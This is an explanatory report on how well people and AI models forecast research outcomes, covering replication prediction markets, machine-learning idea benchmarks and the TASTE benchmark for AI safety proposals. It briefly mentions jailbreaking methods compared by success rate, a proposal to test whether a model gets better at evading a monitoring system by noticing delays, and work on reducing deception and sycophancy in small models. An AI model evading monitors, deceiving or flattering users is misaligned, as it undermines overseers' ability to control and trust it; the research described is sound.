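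Luck also mattered more with only 41 claims. A forecaster who knew nothing and randomly set each forecast at 40% or 60% would beat 0.25 about a quarter of the time, and the best of three independent sets of such forecasts would do so about 60% of the time. The real figure is lower because a team's three entries usually resemble one another, but eight successes among 15 teams are still little evidence of skill by themselves. The gap between the top and bottom fifths is more encouraging, though it depends on the same 41 claims.

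### Human, artificial and mixed markets

If people and software make different mistakes, combining them could produce better forecasts than either alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting researchers trade in the same market as software traders.

The software traders were trained on 402 earlier replications. Each trader represents one past study and buys contracts only on the outcome that study had. It buys when the price is low enough and the new claim is similar enough to its own study on 41 features, such as the reported statistics, the authors' records and the journal. Training keeps the traders that make money and copies them with small random changes.

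In April 2023, 97 researchers traded on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished. Each market lasted 12 hours. Researchers had $25 to invest in each market and kept their winnings from one chosen at random. All 30 claims had an artificial market and a mixed one, but only the 15 in economics, sociology and psychology also had a market with people alone. The results below use the final prices.

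| Forecast | Right, 15 claims | Brier score | AUC | Right, 30 claims | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 9 | 0.244 | 0.66 | | | |
| Mixed | 7 | 0.258 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.246 | 0.65 |
| Software only | 8 | 0.262 | 0.60 | 17 | 0.249 | 0.62 |
| Base rate for every claim | 8 | 0.249 | 0.50 | 17 | 0.246 | 0.50 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the other two kinds. In *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues object that this contradicts the paper's own results, since people alone did far better in psychology and software alone did better in marketing and education. They also point out that the artificial market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, so its 17 correct answers are just the 17 claims that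 did.

The artificial market did worst in psychology, the field with the most training data, probably because the market's prices hardly varied. If every price is about 0.67, the average error depends only on the share of claims that replicate. It is 0.47 when three of five replicate, as in the other five fields, and 0.53 when two of five do, as in psychology. The actual errors were 0.43 to 0.48 in the other fields and 0.53 in psychology.

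The mixed market's AUC of 0.75 on the 15 shared claims suggests that it ranked them well, but with so few claims the standard error is about 0.13. Its Brier score was poor because its average price was 70%, while only 53% of these claims replicated.

With thirty claims, the experiment could rule out that a method is very accurate, but it could easily miss a useful one. A method that was right 73% of the time, like the human markets in the pooled data, would significantly outperform the 57% base rate in only about 40% of experiments this size. Five claims per field are too few to show which type of market suits which field. The experiment therefore leaves open whether mixing people and software helps.

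### Which features carry the signal

Earlier models had looked about as accurate as human prediction markets. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from four replication projects and reported 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77 on studies left out of training. The model did about as well in a preregistered test on separate studies from the Social Science Replication Project, with 71% accuracy and an AUC of 0.73. The useful features were mainly the original sample size, the effect size and whether the claim concerned a simple effect or an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions usually need larger samples to detect, so a significant one from a small study is more likely to be a fluke.

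*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* achieves similar accuracy with the test statistics alone. The idea is easiest to see in an invented field where half of the hypotheses are false and the rest describe effects that a typical study detects 80% of the time. When a published result has a p-value of 0.05, the chance that the effect is real works out at 71%. A replication of the same size then succeeds with probability

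0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.025 = 0.57,

where 0.025 is the chance that a false hypothesis produces a significant result in the right direction. With a p-value of 0.001, the effect is almost certainly real and the chance of replication rises to 79%.

The actual model allows for effects of every size and uses a field's published results to estimate how common each size is. On 70 findings, it had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for the human markets, a negligible difference. The model did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226) but worse on the social-science experiments (0.217 against 0.190).

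Other researchers have emphasized wording. Brian Uzzi, who helped develop a model that analyzes the text of papers, says in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* that the numbers in papers were "basically uncorrelated with replication". That is hard to reconcile with the success of the p-value rule in the pooled market data. The text may still contain useful information, such as how a study measured its outcome, but wording can also reveal the subfield, and subfields differ in how often their findings replicate.

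The case for using author and journal information is weaker. Chakravorti and colleagues included both among their 41 features, but their experiment doesn't show how much either contributed. A model that gives higher scores for prestige could underrate sound work by unknown researchers.

Even a good replication model would help a funder little, because a proposal gives a planned sample size but no results.

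### Leaked outcomes, new fields and gaming

Language models can memorize replication outcomes from their training data, just as they can memorize which papers became famous. The first round of the challenge avoided this problem. SCORE's results are now public, however, and Chocolate Lobster and colleagues note that this contaminates any rerun of the mixed-market experiment. Future tests will need replications that finish after a model's training ends.

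Models may also fail when applied to a new field. Of the 402 outcomes used to train the software traders, 252 came from psychology and only five from education. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticizes a text model that was trained on 388 papers and then used to score about 14,000, many from other journals and subfields. The chance of replication at a given p-value also varies between fields. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* estimates that a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the same sample size in experimental economics, but only 10% among the social-science experiments. This may help explain why teams in the first round of the challenge did so badly despite having the p-values of many claims. Their training data came from earlier replication projects, while SCORE also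 covered many studies based on surveys and government statistics.

If journals or funders used such scores, authors would have a reason to tailor their papers to the model. Wording is the easiest feature to change, since an author could imitate the style of replicable papers, with or without a language model's help, and leave the research no better. Larger samples are harder to fake, and authors who collected them to raise their scores would also produce more reliable findings. A model that relies on sample size should therefore lose less accuracy than one that relies on style, even if the style-based model is more accurate when first tested.

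AI agents could avoid some of these problems by running the replication instead of forecasting it. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE claims. The agents could design and run the analyses fairly well but struggled to find new data. These agents used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current agents may do better. But about half of the claims came from experiments, and replicating those means collecting new data from participants, which takes time and money however good the agent is.

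## Forecasting which machine-learning ideas will work

Many machine-learning experiments finish within hours or days, so researchers can quickly check forecasts of their results. In 2025 a language model trained on past results picked the better of two published ideas 77% of the time, and the best model in an October 2026 test explained about half of the variation in how much changes to a program helped or hurt it. Human experts have done worse. A panel did no better than chance on 45 pairs of ideas, and in another study reviewers' ratings of proposals barely predicted the ratings of the finished projects.

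Forecasts of which ideas will work can be scored against outcome labels, which record what happened when somebody ran the experiment, or opinion labels, which record what experts thought. Opinion labels can be a poor guide to outcomes even when the experts agree. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something such as a web page on real users. The practitioners agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.53), but only 48.5% of their answers were right, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

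### Choosing between two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used published results to set the correct answers for a forecasting test. They had a language model extract the results from papers at leading AI conferences and summarize each method without revealing the results. They then paired methods that the same paper had compared, because results from different papers may reflect different set-ups. The correct answer was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. One pair consists of two methods for "jailbreaking" a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety rules), compared by their success rates on three benchmarks.

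Students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

To build the forecasting system, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training it scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. They describe this performance as no better than random guessing.

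That description is probably too harsh. The models saw each pair of ideas in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, the baseline used in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026). A model that guesses once per pair and sticks to its guess would score 50%. So a score of 52% could come from a model that has no forecasting ability, or from one that answers consistently on 70% of pairs and is right about 74% of those.

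To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Each of 45 pairs went to five researchers who specialized in its topic. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert in each specialty, chosen with hindsight, raises the human accuracy to 60.0%.

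The system beat the panel by seven pairs, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin. If the system and the panel make unrelated mistakes, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result is better evidence that the experts were poor forecasters, since a panel with a true accuracy much above 65% would rarely do so badly. But the experts spent only nine minutes on each judgment, far less than a researcher would spend before committing months to a project.

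The experts also had little shared opinion for a model to learn, unlike the A/B testers. On average they sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time.

### Checks for memorised answers and shortcuts

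To guard against memorised results, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair was published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end. They also let the system search only for papers from before that date. Conference papers often circulate as preprints months before publication, so some results may still have been available to the system.

A stronger check used ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers had carried them out for a separate study, and Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to beat. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The 50% expected from guessing may also be the wrong baseline, because if most of the new ideas failed to beat the standard method, always betting against the new idea could have scored as well. The paper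 doesn't report how many failed.

A model can also pick the winning idea from clues that have little to do with merit. Authors seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals, so a model should do well by always choosing the newer idea. The system was about equally accurate when the older idea won, which suggests that it wasn't doing this. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect.

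Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose other features the system might use as shortcuts, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winner had the feature and 68.5% where it did not. The system seems to rely somewhat on features such as complexity and specialization, but it still does well when the winner lacks them.

These checks don't fix the problem that the summaries come from finished papers, which authors write after they know which method won. Even without results, a description can reveal the authors' confidence or details they settled by trial and error, and a funder reading a proposal has neither of these clues.

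Mule and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the best scores on each benchmark. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. This is weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' result because the training and test ideas come from the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time.

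On newer pairs from outside NLP, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, under the same two-order rule. These pairs included near ties, which made the test harder, but the small model's advantage had also almost disappeared. A version of it scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. Mule and colleagues compare this with untrained GPT-4.1's 51.4%, though the trained system's 77% is the more natural comparison. Qwen3 was released in 2025, so its training data may include some of the test papers.

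### Ratings before and after the work

In all these tests, someone had already judged the ideas worth carrying out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, removed much of that selection by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea within a preferred topic. NLP experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. All concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. They could adjust details such as datasets but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers, and the study compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the ideas alone.

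| Criterion (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 | -0.08 | -0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 | 0.21 | -0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 | 0.16 | -0.09 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria, but their final scores were lower. The difference between the two groups' declines is statistically significant on every criterion, but the difference between their final scores is not, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

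The correlations bear more directly on forecasting, and none is distinguishable from zero. With 24 ideas, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.3. Combining the two groups gives correlations of about 0.11 for effectiveness and 0.02 for the overall score, each plus or minus roughly 0.3. Noise in the reviews explains some of the weakness of these correlations. If both sets of scores were as reliable as those of the NeurIPS committees, a correlation of 0.11 would correspond to about 0.2 between the underlying judgments, which is still low.

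The second set of scores only partly measures outcomes. The effectiveness score comes closest, because reviewers were asked whether the measured results beat established methods. The excitement and overall scores are opinions, though informed by results.

The reviewers' comments help explain why the scores moved. Before the work was done, some reviewers wrote that they were assuming the experiments would succeed. Afterwards, almost all reviewers discussed the actual performance, and they noticed weak comparisons, missing analyses and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned before. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with a cheaper automatic one, which made those projects less impressive, but leaving them out barely changed the gap. It seems that the AI agent was good at writing proposals that sounded promising, and that reviewers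 had little way to tell which would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

### Benchmarks with softer answer keys

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize a flawed research plan. They used 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and had a language model reduce each to a proposal without results. They labeled the proposals using the conference reviewers' opinions. A proposal counted as sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and as unsound if it was 2 or lower, and they excluded proposals with scores in between.

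With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. The stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals, but it didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Their accuracy, averaged across the two groups, was 58.9% with the first prompt and 58.2% with the second, where chance is 50%.

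The best models beat this average. GPT-5.4 reached 69.6% with the ordinary prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69.3% with the strict one. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal with the strict prompt, so its usefulness as a filter depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Both models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the models' apparent errors may not be errors, because the conference reviewers had read the whole paper and may have marked it down for something that appeared only in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher for each. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. That supports the finding that the models are too optimistic, but it only compares their judgments with other opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) likewise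 uses experts' preferences as the answer key for AI safety proposals.

*TastyBench*, an early research update posted online, takes 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason and ranks them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months, which is a measure of attention. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, compared short descriptions of the papers two at a time, and none predicted the ranking well. The update concludes that these models lack superhuman "research taste", the judgment that guides a researcher's choice of projects and experiments.

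No humans took the test, so it is hard to say what score would be superhuman. The update uses a correlation of 0.525 as its benchmark, which Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods section. Human experts might well score near zero, because all 38 papers had at least 20 citations, and conference reviewers' scores hardly predict citations among papers that have already passed a selection. Text-based citation forecasts have done much better on broader samples, so the narrow range of papers may explain much of the failure.

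*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of question in one benchmark. The researchers gave models a frozen set of files from before a cutoff date and scored their answers against later events. Some models could also act as agents, searching the files and running code.

| Question | Answer key | Kind of label | Gain from working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four papers will be cited most? | Citations by November 2025 | Outcome | About 10 points |
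| Which award tier will a paper reach? | Conference decisions | Opinion | Little |
| What will a professor work on next? | Publications in 2025 | Outcome | About 60 points |
| How well will an AI model score on a benchmark? | Leaderboards in October 2025 | Outcome | Almost none |

Only the first two questions concern the merit of an idea. The third is about whether researchers will continue their earlier line of work, and the large gain is probably because an agent that can look up their earlier papers finds this much easier to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall accuracy in the January 2026 results, at 55.8%, but an average over such different questions is a poor measure of the ability to judge research.

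The award results are difficult to interpret. Random guessing among the four tiers would be right 25% of the time. On the 2025 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 33.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0%. A score that low suggests the model failed to complete the task, and 28.7% of the agent runs that Ye and colleagues examined had hit their message limit before giving an answer. Most models did better on the 2025 papers than on older ones, the opposite of what memorization would produce, but the two sets may differ in difficulty. GPT-5.2's training data run to the end of August 2025, so many of the 2025 awards predate its cutoff.

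The citation question has a very short horizon, because the papers appeared at two conferences in 2025 and Ye and colleagues counted their citations that November.

### The strongest models in late 2026

In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested whether current models could predict both whether an idea would help and how large its effect would be (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026). Three AI models proposed changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds, then made the changes and measured the new scores. Five models, given the code and the proposed change, predicted those scores before seeing them. The analysis compares the predictions with the measured scores for 269 ideas.

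Asking for the change in score was sensible, because a forecaster asked for the final score could look accurate without understanding the idea. *MLE-World* (2026) found that task statistics alone predict many final scores.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction | Actual change for each unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
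| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

An R² of 0.49 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.70. Using a simple bell-curve model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would deliver, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variance on one and 2% on another.

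The last column of the table is calculated from their results and contradicts one of their conclusions. They fitted a line that predicts the forecast from the outcome and found slopes below 1 for every model (0.61 for Opus 5.5), from which they conclude that the models underestimate the size of changes. But any imperfect forecaster produces such a slope. If forecasts are right on average, the slope equals R², which for Opus 5.5 would be 0.49. Someone using the forecasts needs the line in the other direction, and its slope is R² divided by the first slope:

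0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80.

When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one unit, the actual gain averages about 0.8 units. All five models overestimate the size of the changes they predict.

The accuracy figures probably overstate the models' forecasting ability. To obtain both good and bad results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse. These harmful ideas had to be plausible, but they may still be fairly easy to tell apart from real attempts at improvement. Mixing the two also widens the range of outcomes, which raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. In real research every idea is an attempt to improve something, so R² would probably be lower.

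Researchers also rarely make just one forecast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. Each model chose an experiment, a separate AI programmer ran it, and the model used the results to choose the next. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

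In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is more impressive than the seven-pair lead in Wen and colleagues' study because it was measured against real outcomes and against the best of several experts. But the multiplier measures more than forecasting. A model that made poor first guesses could still do well by learning quickly from its mistakes, and speculative work with slow feedback offers few chances to do that.

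### What a higher score leaves out

All these tests take the goal as given. A funder who knows which of two jailbreaking methods works better still doesn't know whether jailbreaking deserves more money than another problem. Wen and colleagues also exclude papers that aim at understanding instead of performance, and ideas with fewer than three benchmarks, so their data would mostly lack work that defines a new problem or shows that an accepted benchmark measures the wrong thing.

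The forecasts also cover short periods. The projects that Si and colleagues commissioned had to fit into three months, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. But a research agenda may succeed through later projects that build on an unimpressive first result. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that the first experiment will fail to beat the standard method and still be wrong about the agenda.

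Ideas that nobody tried are the hardest gap to fill, because they have no outcomes. Published comparisons mostly involve methods that their authors believed in and that worked well enough to report. A model trained on them learns to distinguish good published methods from less good ones, but an automated system that generates hundreds of ideas needs to pick out a few good ones from a mass of bad ones. Suppose that one idea in ten would work, and that a filter approves 77% of those and rejects 77% of the rest. Of the ideas it approves, the share that work is

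0.1 × 0.77 / (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.23) = 0.27.

That nearly triples the success rate and could save a lot of computing time, but almost three quarters of the approved ideas would still fail. The filter would also discard nearly a quarter of the good ideas, and the laboratory wouldn't find out which ones unless it also tested a random sample of the rejected ideas.

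## Judging AI safety research proposals

Most AI safety proposals never lead to a result that could test a forecast about them, so researchers have mostly compared such forecasts with other people's opinions. In TASTE, a benchmark from August 2026, experienced researchers who compared the same two proposals initially agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement reached 77% only on 92 pairs that passed several filters, and the best AI model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of those. Neither figure measures whether anyone can predict which safety research will be useful.

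### Safety research and speculative agendas

AI safety researchers try to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. Much of their work is ordinary machine learning, such as training a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something and measuring how often it admits this. Other work concerns systems that don't exist yet.

A research agenda is speculative to the extent that its value depends on assumptions nobody can test yet. One example is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A single project in this area may have a clear result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker model, which stands in for a human supervisor. The agents outperformed human researchers. But the agenda as a whole will be valuable only if methods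 that work on today's models also work on much more capable ones.

### How TASTE got its answer key

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from these the questions that might have motivated them. The team added more questions and kept 45 in total. Claude then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

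One proposal concerns AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The project would test whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system gets better at evading it, for example by noticing delays. It would compare attacks by models with different amounts of inside knowledge. Building the monitoring system would take about three weeks. All the proposals are for similarly short experimental projects, so TASTE provides little evidence of how well anyone judges a whole agenda. The selection also favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues think this improved quality but reduced novelty, which makes the benchmark a poor test of how researchers respond to unfamiliar ideas.

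The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, leaving out ties.

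| Preferences compared | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Same, for proposals on different questions | 79% | 135 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

If scores are bell-shaped and two judges' scores have a correlation of r, the judges will prefer the same proposal from a random pair with probability

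1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Agreement of 53% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The correlation of 0.24 between British grant reviewers would give 58% agreement, just about within the margin of error. The TASTE judges also had a harder task, because one model had written all the proposals and the selection had already removed many of the weaker ones.

Baig and colleagues credit the discussions, combined with the confidence filter, for the rise from 53% to 68%. The table gives little evidence that discussion helps by itself. Agreement across all preferences fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly confident researchers it rose by nine points, but this could easily be chance because there were so few comparisons. Two people who discuss a proposal may settle on a view that the other pair doesn't share, as probably happened within the NeurIPS committees.

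To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They included pairs of proposals written for different questions, which are far more numerous, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. For many of these, no researcher from the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the team estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from whoever had scored it. Agreement was 77%, excluding seven pairs with tied scores. For the 50 pairs they could check against a single researcher's scores for both proposals, they report 83%.

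The filters use only the first researcher's confidence and scores, so they don't select directly for agreement. But Baig and colleagues checked the filters on the same data that produced the 77%, so new data might give a somewhat lower figure. Dropping the surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule gave figures from 70% to 82%.

### What the answer key leaves out

After discussion, only 18 of the 285 comparisons between proposals on the same question met both conditions. On the other 267, the figures in the table imply agreement of a little under 50%. Experienced researchers can apparently agree when one of them is sure and sees a large difference, but most of the decisions a funder would face don't meet those conditions.

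Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. A model's score on TASTE therefore depends largely on how well it predicts the confident opinions of two people, although their colleagues usually shared those opinions.

The judges also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work, and 6% to confusing text.

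More time would help less with substantive disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could settle some of the factual disagreements, but not those about systems nobody has built, and they cannot settle how much weight novelty should get.

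Even with unlimited time, the answer key would still consist of opinion labels. It records which proposal researchers preferred, not which project later succeeded.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the label on 60% of the pairs. The lowest score was about 41%, and none of the other 18 models could be distinguished from chance.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% is close to what luck could produce. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average. This calculation treats the models and pairs as independent, which they aren't. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

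Those figures imply that Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is well below chance. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were told to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The models therefore failed partly because they didn't follow instructions, which may be easier to fix than poor judgment.

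The comparison with the researchers' 77% is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers gave their scores after a discussion with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

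Models do much better when experiments determine the correct answer, as in TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert on average. But Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and TasteVal tests only the experimental part. Someone deciding which safety agenda to fund mostly has to pick the problem.

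### A test of applicants' judgment

MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people a round with AI safety mentors, has tested applicants' research judgment. For the summer 2026 round, many mentors opted in to an exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether the results predicted which applicants mentors later put on a ranked list for offers.

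Among 393 applicants, the AUC was 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694). Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who scored in the test's top tier and 12% of those who scored in the bottom tier.

A composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills did about as well as the test, with an AUC of 0.624. MATS concludes that the test adds no dramatic value beyond the composite. That may be too pessimistic, because the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Combining two unrelated predictors of this strength would give an AUC of about 0.68 if both are roughly bell-shaped.

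The 393 applicants who took the test were not a random sample of the 791 at that stage. They had better composite scores than the rest, and mentors ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. MATS thinks this makes the AUC too high, but range restriction would make it too low, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

A more serious problem is that mentors seem to have seen the test results. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI on the test. Their average score was as high as the top tier's, but mentors ranked only three of them, which MATS takes to mean that mentors didn't rely on the scores alone. If mentors used the results to rank applicants, the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test. In any case, a mentor's ranking is another opinion label, and it applies to a person rather than a project. Evaluating the test properly would require following the fellows' later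 research.

### Human ideas against automated search

Where a safety problem has an agreed measure, researchers can try ideas out instead of rating them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, they measured what share of the gap to a perfect score a training method closed:

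share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another scores √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, even if it does well on the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

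Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, testing them and reading one another's results. Separately, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues then tested the ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

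This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault, while the researchers submitted about four and couldn't revise them. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, an agent's idea would win about 97% of the time on any one fault and about 80% of the time on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that picking the best of 150 noisy results inflates the agents' score.

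Their results suggest that foresight matters less when tests take little time and computing power. Each method took about 30 minutes to train on a single processor. In a further experiment, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. With so many attempts, a poor starting point does little harm. A speculative agenda, however, may allow only one attempt, over several years.

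Chen and colleagues report no forecasts, by people or by models, of which ideas would win. They suggest a future project to build a model that predicts whether a method will work, mainly for faults that appear only in long and expensive experiments. The 28 researchers presumably expected their ideas to succeed, but none did on three of the faults, which suggests some overconfidence. However, a Brier score cannot be calculated because the researchers' probabilities were not stated.

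The study did produce good material for such a test. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, without results, and could not change it afterwards. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers. Researchers and models could read a sample and predict the scores, which would give outcome labels for at least one kind of safety research. The labels would still cover only faults that researchers can already measure, and a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

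### Looking back at funded grants

For more speculative work, the closest available measure of the outcome is often someone's later opinion. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Verdict | Grants | Money |
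|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

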